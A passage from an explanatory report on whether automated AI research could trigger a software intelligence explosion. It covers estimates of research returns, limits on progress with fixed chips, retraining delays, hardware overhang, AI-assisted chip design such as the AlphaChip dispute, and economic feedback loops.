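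To estimate the capability return, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the time human experts need for METR's tasks. Each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people do half of all research work, one doubling leaves them 20% and the next leaves them 8%. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. The resulting estimate is 3.45, far above the threshold.

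Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, which is a firmer result. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurred, more than all the other inputs together.

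The efficiency return is probably lower than 1.07 if research effort includes experiments. Tadepalli measures research effort by staff alone, whereas Cunningham and colleagues include experimental compute and assume that effort tripled each year. At that growth rate, the return falls to about 0.84, and improvements in AI would not keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli's model also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, which would make continued acceleration even less likely.

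## How far could a system improve on a fixed stock of chips?

Even if AI systems did all the work of AI research and never ran short of compute for experiments, better software could improve them only so far on the same chips. Researchers at Forethought have tried to estimate that limit and how fast AI might reach it.

### A model with compute frozen

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden present the model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The model starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company gets no more compute after that. Better software gives it more and better AI researchers, who improve the software further.

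The model counts progress in software doublings. One doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. After automation, the time each doubling takes follows the rule

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here r is the number of times software doubles when the total research labor spent on it doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and if it is below 1, progress slows. The value of p sets how much extra labor speeds up progress. At p = 0.3, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 23% faster. As software approaches its limit, r falls steadily to zero and improvement stops.

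| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress at the start | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn randomly from these ranges. In 57% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18%, at least ten years did. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, three years of progress would be about 42 points.

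They also assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from compute. With compute frozen, three years of AI progress would therefore take six years' worth of software progress.

### What drives the result

The model's results depend mostly on the initial speed-up it assumes. If software progress kept its initial speed for a year, a speed-up of more than six times would be enough for three years of AI progress, and more than 20 times for ten. Under the assumed range of initial speed-ups, the chances of exceeding those levels are 60% and 17%, almost the same as the model's results. The feedback loop changes individual runs a great deal, but the runs in which progress speeds up roughly cancel out those in which it slows down.

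The size of the speed-up is partly a guess. Five AI researchers surveyed estimated that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, which implies about 10 times faster for software alone. A simple formula gives 15 times, and Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution between labor and compute of 1. At 0.7, the estimate for US manufacturing, the speed-up in software progress would be only about fourfold, too little to fit three years of progress into one unless progress then accelerated.

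The estimate of r started from image recognition, where researcher numbers and training efficiency are both fairly well documented. Davidson and Houlden then adjusted it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterward |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Methods applied after pretraining improve too | 4 |
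| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for methods suited to ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

With r at 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. Once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit, r falls below 1 and progress starts to slow. Fitting ten years of progress into one usually requires a much higher r, a distant limit and a large initial speed-up.

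A version of the model in which AI takes over research gradually gives a similar chance of three years of progress in one year (59%) but a higher chance of ten years of progress in one year (32%). That version starts earlier, when software has more room to improve, so Davidson and Houlden gave it a higher r and a more distant limit.

### How much room software has left

Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the limit starts from the human brain. They put a lifetime of human learning at about 10^24 FLOP and assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10^28 FLOP to train. If that AI is about as skilled as a human, matching the brain's efficiency would cut training compute by a factor of about 10,000. They allow for a factor anywhere from 100 to a million.

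The brain is probably not the most efficient learner either. It has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 seconds of experience in 30 years, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that 20 tokens per parameter was best for language models. If the same rule applied to brains, a system trained in the right proportions could match a brain with 10,000 to 100,000 times less compute. People also spend little of their lives studying what their work requires. Multiplying factors like these gave a further gain of 10^4 to 10^14 times, but Davidson and Houlden cut the top figure to 10^10 because some of the factors may overlap. The total gain is 10^6 to 10^16 times.

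This is the weakest part of the model. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their rule to language models, and nobody has shown that it holds for brains. Even the low end of the range, a millionfold gain, is much larger than the recorded gains in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden found. Their main example is a hundredfold gain over three years at GPT-2's level of performance.

### Methods that pay off only with more compute

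Progress on fixed chips could also slow long before it reaches such a limit if the methods still to be found need larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect in the history of language models. Anson Ho and others had estimated in 2024 that better methods made pretraining about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues first took a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and changed one component at a time to see how much more or less compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the Transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements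 overlap.

Including published estimates for other advances, such as better training data, raises the total to about 76 times. That is still almost 300 times smaller than 22,000.

The researchers then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a fairly weak Transformer and 29 times as much to match a stronger one. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the researchers' figure for a notable model in 2023, gives the following gains over the LSTM.

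| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Does the gain grow with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 times | Yes |
| From Kaplan's proportions of parameters and text to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | Yes, at large scale |
| Other changes | 2.6 times | No |
| All together | About 3,360 times | Mostly |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total logarithmic gain. At 10^16 FLOP, all the changes together might give only about a 20-fold gain.

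The extrapolation is very long. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, while Chinchilla had 70 billion. Developers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two curves by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

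Some of the measured progress in efficiency came from using more compute, which a fixed stock of chips would limit. Compared with the LSTM, modern models appear to become about 63% more efficient each year as developers train larger ones, even if nobody invents anything new. That yearly gain would stop if developers stopped increasing compute. Compared with an ordinary Transformer of the same size, the same models have a constant twofold advantage from their mixture-of-experts design.

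Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case, C = min(A, T) × T, in which better methods (A) add nothing to capability (C) once A exceeds training compute (T). If A is already 1,000, doubling T from 10 to 20 raises C fourfold, from 100 to 400. In this case, methods discovered during a freeze in compute would raise capability only once new chips arrived.

Davidson and Houlden allowed for this when they cut r from 3 to 1.7. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that progress might run half as fast with training compute held constant, and says this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion." Halving r from 3 to 1.5 instead would lower Davidson and Houlden's final estimate from 1.2 to about 1.05. A slightly larger cut would put it below 1, and progress would slow from the start.

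### Would researchers find different methods?

With compute frozen, researchers might look harder for methods that make good use of small runs, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. University researchers with few chips already do this to some extent. Methods that need large runs have been important in the past, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers this only weak evidence that the historical record is a poor guide to future progress.

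Since 2019, the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss has fallen 700-fold. This is some evidence that progress is possible without larger runs. Because the target stayed the same, the fall would be hard to explain if most new methods helped only larger models.

So far, however, AI agents have quickly run out of such improvements. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors to the same project said that each 1% speed-up took about $2,500 of their labor. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly leveled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars on inference and experiments. The agents' results come from a single run, and newer models may do better. If the pattern holds, a company could run many more AI researchers and still get little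 more from its chips.

### The time a training run takes

Besides compute, the time it takes to train each new model could slow a developer down. In early 2025, training a leading model took about three months. At the median speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's model, software would double every 11 days, or about nine times during a 100-day run.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, suggest several ways to improve AI without a full training run each time. A developer could make improvements that don't require a new model, such as better prompts, better tools for agents and short rounds of further training. It could also modify parts of an existing model. A more radical option is a new kind of AI that needs little or no training.

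A developer can also use some of its efficiency gains to make training faster. Suppose runs take two months and new methods make training 30 times as efficient. The developer could use a factor of 3 to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration of progress. Under its median assumptions, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles if no retraining is needed. With retraining it takes six doublings, because one goes toward halving the length of the training run, so acceleration is about 20% slower. If the pace would otherwise double with every software doubling, retraining raises the requirement from one doubling to two, a much larger relative delay.

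The delay is longer if companies automate research suddenly, while training runs are still long. The table shows how many months a simple version of the model takes to reach infinite capability, a stand-in for whatever limit would stop a real system.

| Software doublings needed for the pace to double | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
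| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Long training runs therefore make an explosion within a few months unlikely, but in these models they don't prevent one. This conclusion assumes that a shorter run can be split efficiently among the same chips. That could be difficult, because chips with less work to do between messages spend more of their time waiting.

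Shorter runs would also reduce capability more if the best methods work only at large scale. On the same chips, a run that takes a third of the time uses a third of the compute. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, that cuts capability to a ninth when A is larger than T.

### Hardware overhang

The estimates so far assume that a developer already uses its chips for AI, but better software could also bring in chips that are doing other work. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software for them. The first such system could then quickly be followed by many more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the idea in his book *Superintelligence* to discuss how suddenly AI might advance after reaching human level.

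People now use "compute overhang" to mean two different things. *Taboo “compute overhang”* distinguishes the chips available to run human-level AI once it exists from the room developers have to train larger models before then. A developer can have many chips for running such AI but little room to train larger models, or the reverse.

The recent AI boom began with something like an overhang, because AI companies could draw on factories that were already making graphics chips for games. Second Thoughts compares the boom to the spread of the World Wide Web, which was fast because homes and offices already had computers, many with modems.

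By 2026, little of that spare capacity was left, and even chips several years old were hard to rent. More efficient software probably doesn't leave chips idle for long either. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that when developers can do more with each chip, they have reason to buy more.

But an overhang can exist even when no chips are idle, as long as somebody could switch some of them to a better use. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers used only about 38% of the AI compute then running. A company with much better software could probably outbid many of the other users, though leases and long contracts would slow it down.

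A developer can move its own chips to training much faster. In 90 days, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents could have trained a model with nearly seven times the compute of Grok 4, if the links between its sites had allowed it. At a slope of 6.5, that would have added about 12 ECI points, a little less than a year of progress at the frontier. But OpenAI would have had to stop serving customers and running experiments for three months.

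Even busy chips waste some of their capacity. Perfect kernels would make training only about three to seven times as fast, and real kernels achieve much smaller gains. Redesigning the model can help more when memory is the limit. DeepSeek, for example, cut the memory its models need per stored token by about three quarters.

For running finished AI systems, the overhang could still be very large. Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once, even after accounting for the chip shortage. If software made those agents as good at research as people, companies would have far more researchers than they could hire, although they would have to take the chips away from paying customers.

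### The physical limit on computing

The energy each operation takes limits hardware itself. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) calculates this limit from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information at a given temperature. One joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits.

An 8-bit FLOP takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least eight bits. Davidson and colleagues round this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps, which puts the limit on efficiency at about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Chips in early 2025 did about 10^13 FLOP per joule, so they used roughly three million times as much energy as the limit requires. Complete systems use more, because servers also need power for other parts. Colossus 2 uses about 850 watts per H100-equivalent, or roughly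 2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule.

A developer that keeps its present chips can't close any of that gap with software, which can reduce the number of operations but not the energy the chip needs for each one. New chips can close it only gradually. Epoch AI estimates that the current way of making chips leaves room for about a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, that will take about 16 years. Reaching Landauer's limit would take more than 40 years at the same rate and require a different kind of chip.

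Reversible computing might allow further gains. Landauer's limit applies only when a computer throws information away, so a chip that kept enough information to run every step backward could in principle use less energy. Davidson and colleagues mention this possibility but do not estimate how much it could add.

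## Can AI speed up the supply of its own hardware?

Once software is close to the limits of a set of chips, further progress needs new hardware. AI could help supply it by designing better chips, which do more arithmetic for the same money and power, or by helping people build more chips, factories and power plants. AI has begun to speed up design, which is mostly done on computers, but it has so far done much less for manufacturing and construction, which depend on physical processes.

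### From a design to working chips

To design a chip, engineers decide what it should do and how its parts fit together. They describe its logic in code, test the code in simulation, and work out where every circuit and wire will go. The design stage ends with tape-out, when they send the design to the factory. The factory makes samples, and the engineers test them and correct mistakes before mass production begins. Custom chips usually take 18 months to two years to design, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years from concept to tape-out for the most advanced chips.

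OpenAI's Jalapeño took much less. OpenAI (2026) gives nine months from initial design to tape-out and says its own models sped up parts of the work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months, starting when OpenAI began hiring the team in mid-2024. They expect most of the chips to come off the production line at the end of 2027. Their dates give a rough timeline of 41 months:

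| Stage of Jalapeño | Approximate dates | Months | Share of the total | Can AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and early planning | Mid-2024 to early 2025 | 7 | 17% | Partly |
| Design up to tape-out | Early 2025 to November 2025 | 9 | 22% | Yes |
| Making the first samples | November 2025 to May 2026 | 6 | 15% | Hardly |
| Testing, revision and growth to high volume | May 2026 to late 2027 | 19 | 46% | Testing and software, but not manufacturing |

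The design steps that AI can automate therefore cover about a fifth of the development time, or two fifths if the 16-month count is right. If AI had finished the nine-month design stage instantly, the project would still have taken 32 months. AI is also only part of the reason that design took just nine months, because Broadcom, OpenAI's partner on the chip, reuses much of its logic from one custom design to the next.

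Each revision of a chip adds manufacturing time, because the new version has to go through the factory again however quickly engineers or AI systems find the improvements. OpenAI already has a second version of Jalapeño in the factory, with about 25% more performance per watt than the first.

Chip companies can start on the next design before the last one ships, so new generations can arrive more often than every 41 months. Faster design would still help, because engineers could finalize a chip later, when they know more about the models it will run.

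### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip automates one design step, deciding where a chip's large blocks, such as its memories, should go. It places the blocks one at a time on a grid. Other software then arranges the small circuits around them and scores the layout on wire length and on how crowded the circuits and wires are. AlphaChip learns from these scores by reinforcement learning. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts.

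In 2023 other researchers tested AlphaChip and reported that human experts and simulated annealing both did better. Simulated annealing is a much older technique that tries random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. AlphaChip's developers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) that the critics had not run the method properly because they skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip practices on other chip blocks. On one test processor, AlphaChip without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what the pre-trained version produced in six. The developers said the critics had also used 26 processes to gather experience instead of 512, stopped training early, and tested on older manufacturing technology.

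The critics, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), then reran their tests in a later version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which covers events up to November 2025. They started from Google's own pre-trained model, used 256 processes, doubled the recommended training and added test cases at 7 nanometers. Simulated annealing and human experts still outperformed Google's method, with far less computing power. Google's data and code were still not fully public.

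Google has used AlphaChip for 10 layouts in its fifth-generation v5e TPU, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. This is good evidence that the layouts work in real chips, but it doesn't settle whether another method would have done as well. In a blind comparison at Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program on 13 of 20 blocks and another on 15, but Google's software licenses forbid it to publish the details. *Nature* investigated complaints about the AlphaChip paper and upheld it in a 2024 addendum. Both sides have interests at stake. Igor Markov, another prominent critic, held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software.

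The dispute matters less for the supply of hardware than its intensity suggests, because simulated annealing is also automatic and placing blocks is a small part of the 41 months. The important claim is that AlphaChip gets better with each chip it works on, since that would make it part of a feedback loop. Cheng and colleagues consider the benefit of pre-training still unconfirmed.

### Newer work on chip design

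Language models can now help with many more steps of chip design. OpenAI used AI to help design Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits, though people still chose the architecture. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that the chip's matrix units were 10% smaller and its vector units 8% smaller than human designs. If matrix units fill a third of a chip, making them 10% smaller frees only about 3% of its area.

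Redwood, from the startup Architect Labs, went further. Two people wrote the specification, and the company says its AI then wrote and checked the logic in under two weeks. But nobody has manufactured Redwood, which runs on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that can imitate other designs. Its claimed 3.4-fold efficiency advantage over a small Nvidia computer is a projection. Kundu's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* describes a simple processor that an AI agent from another startup, Verkor.io, designed in 12 hours from 219 words of instructions. That design has run only in simulation and would be about as fast as a cheap Intel chip from 2011.

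AI can also find new design ideas, though the gains shrink where people have already searched hard. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* describes ArchAgent, a system from Berkeley researchers that searched for better rules for deciding which data a processor should drop from its fast memory. In two days it found a rule that beat the best earlier one by 5.3% on Google's workloads. On an older set of tests that researchers had studied for years, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%.

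Chip companies will soon be able to buy agents of this kind. Synopsys planned to release a platform with seven specialized design agents by the end of 2026, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026).

### Each new chip needs new software

Each new chip design is unfamiliar at first, so faster hardware progress creates more porting work. OpenAI had to write the software for its Jalapeño chip from scratch, and some of the kernels run to about 3,000 lines. People worked closely with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, on the early kernels. Codex later wrote kernels for DeepSeek's form of attention without help from the kernel engineers. Tuning more than doubled the chip's output at some settings in less than two weeks, so at those settings it had started well below its potential.

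The loss grows as chips change more often. The table extends the earlier example to shorter gaps between chips, still assuming that a new chip runs at a third of its tuned speed during porting. It shows how much of its tuned output each chip delivers before the next one replaces it.

| Time between new chips | Porting takes six months | Porting takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 83% | 97% |
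| 12 months | 67% | 94% |
| 6 months | 33% | 89% |

If porting software to a new chip takes six months, a developer that changed chips every six months would never run one at full speed. Faster chip design is therefore worth much more to a developer that can also port quickly. A developer loses less performance when the new chip is similar enough to the old one to reuse its kernels, but keeping the chips similar rules out some improvements.

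Chip designers can make porting easier. Jalapeño has hardware caches, so its programmers do not have to copy all data by hand, as they do on Ascend. It also handles small matrices well. OpenAI built a simulator that predicts the chip's speed to within 5%, which lets engineers test kernels without the hardware.

### Building more chips, factories and power plants

Building more hardware involves less thinking and more physical work:

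| Step | Typical time | Where AI could help | What sets the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a chip factory | Three to four years | Planning, scheduling, tuning the machines | Construction and delivery of machines |
| Building a 1 GW data center and its power supply | 1 to 3.6 years | Design, scheduling, permit applications | Construction, electrical equipment, official decisions |
| Making chips from wafers | About 16 weeks | Reducing defects | Adding layers one after another |
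| Installing the chips | Weeks to months | Finding faults | Moving and connecting the racks |

AI could quickly increase the supply of compute by helping existing factories make fewer faulty chips. But a factory where 80% of chips already work can increase its supply by at most a quarter this way. After that, supply can grow only as fast as people or robots build new factories.

The physical limits are far away. Davidson and colleagues estimated in their essay on physical limits that AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025. They think that share could rise about a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could raise the energy supply about 3,000-fold, which together would let AI use 300,000 times as much power. AI's share has grown since then. If its power use keeps rising about 1.8-fold a year, as current chip sales imply, the first hundredfold would last roughly eight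 years from that estimate. The speed of construction is likely to limit growth long before then.

### The economic loop

AI can get more hardware by earning the money to pay for it, without designing chips or building factories itself. More capable AI attracts more customers and investors, the developer spends their money on compute, and the compute makes the next model more capable. OpenAI calls this a flywheel. In an optimistic example, 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* supposes that a chip costs $2 an hour to run and does work worth $20 or even $200. By comparison, Anthropic earned about $2 for each dollar it spent on compute in mid-2026.

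Cunningham and colleagues work out when this loop and the research loop together would make AI progress speed up by itself. They follow a 1% rise in capability through three channels and add up the further rise that each one brings:

- Better AI finds better methods, which raise capability. This is the research loop, whose strength they put below the threshold for now.
- Better AI raises income, which pays for more training compute and data.
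- Better AI raises income, which pays for more experiments and more AI researchers, who find better methods.

Progress accelerates if the three channels together bring back more than 1%. In symbols, the condition is

p × q/β + y × (t + d) + q × y × (e + k)/β > 1

As before, β measures how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency rises. The other letters are elasticities, each giving the percentage effect of a 1% rise in something. The values in the last column are made up for illustration.

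| Symbol | A 1% rise in | raises | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Capability | The rate of algorithmic improvement | 0.5% |
| q | Algorithmic efficiency | Capability | 1% |
| y | Capability | Income | 0.5% |
| t + d | Training compute and data | Capability | 0.5% |
| e + k | Compute for experiments and for AI researchers | The rate of algorithmic improvement | 0.6% |

With β equal to 1, the research loop contributes 0.5, training compute and data 0.25, and research compute 0.3. Each is far below 1, so improvements would fade if any one acted alone. Together they add up to 1.05, so each round of improvement is 5% larger than the one before.

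The formula assumes that 1% more income buys 1% more compute. That is reasonable for one small company, but in 2026 many companies bid for the same chips and prices rose. If 1% more income bought only 0.5% more compute and data, the two economic channels would be half as strong, the sum would fall to about 0.78, and progress would slow down again.

The channels also work at different speeds. A developer can use a better training method in its next run, but a chip it orders today may take a year or more to arrive. Partly for this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower, and they leave those loops out of their estimate of the current threshold. The full condition depends on five more elasticities, which they do not estimate.

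### Software and hardware research together

The same reasoning applies to different fields of research. Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.7% improvement in software and 0.4% in chips, and a 1% improvement in chips leads to a further 0.7% in chips and 0.4% in software. In either field alone, the gains would shrink each round, from 1% to 0.7% to 0.49%. But if both fields improve by 1% at the start, each gains 0.7% + 0.4% = 1.1% in the next round, and the gains keep growing.

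When there are more fields, economists put these effects in a table, M, with one row and one column for each field. The table's largest eigenvalue, written ρ(M), is the factor by which the whole set of improvements eventually grows each round. Improvement accelerates if ρ(M) is above 1, and in the example it is 1.1.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of model to AI. The model includes both the links between research fields and the loop in which higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. A real economy would reach some limit first, so the result means only that growth would keep speeding up until then.

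The 5% is striking because it suggests that AI would need to do only a little of the work outside software. But the simulation starts with software research fully automated, which nobody has achieved. Tasks that only people can do might also hold everything else back. In the model, such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Whether AI can do so is hardest to judge for physical work.

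### Can investment keep growing faster than the economy?

Spending on computing infrastructure can't grow faster than the economy forever, because it would eventually take up the whole economy. In the first quarter of 2026, investment in AI data centers, hardware and networks came to 1.4% of US GDP, double the earlier 0.7%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the share doubled every year, it would pass 11% in early 2029 and reach 45% in early 2031. The world economy is about four times as large, so drawing on all of it would add only two years.

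Money could run short sooner, because companies need it before AI has earned it back. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash their businesses bring in in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings to keep increasing their spending.

Compute can grow even when spending doesn't, because each new generation of chips does more for the same money. Using AI to design chips would matter most in that case. If spending grew only as fast as the economy, better chips would provide nearly all the growth in the compute that developers buy each year.

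The other reply is that AI could make the economy grow much faster. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables of what every industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, instead of once every few decades. Investment in compute could then double every year without taking a larger share of the economy.

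That growth would need robots to do the physical work, and robots are scarce. Robot production now doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, and it can't grow much faster until new robot factories open. A shortage of precision gears limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output, although Epoch AI expects that limit to rise. AI might eventually remove these limits, but it would have to start with the factories, machines and workers that exist now. So for the first few years, the money to buy compute would have to come from an economy growing at about its present speed.
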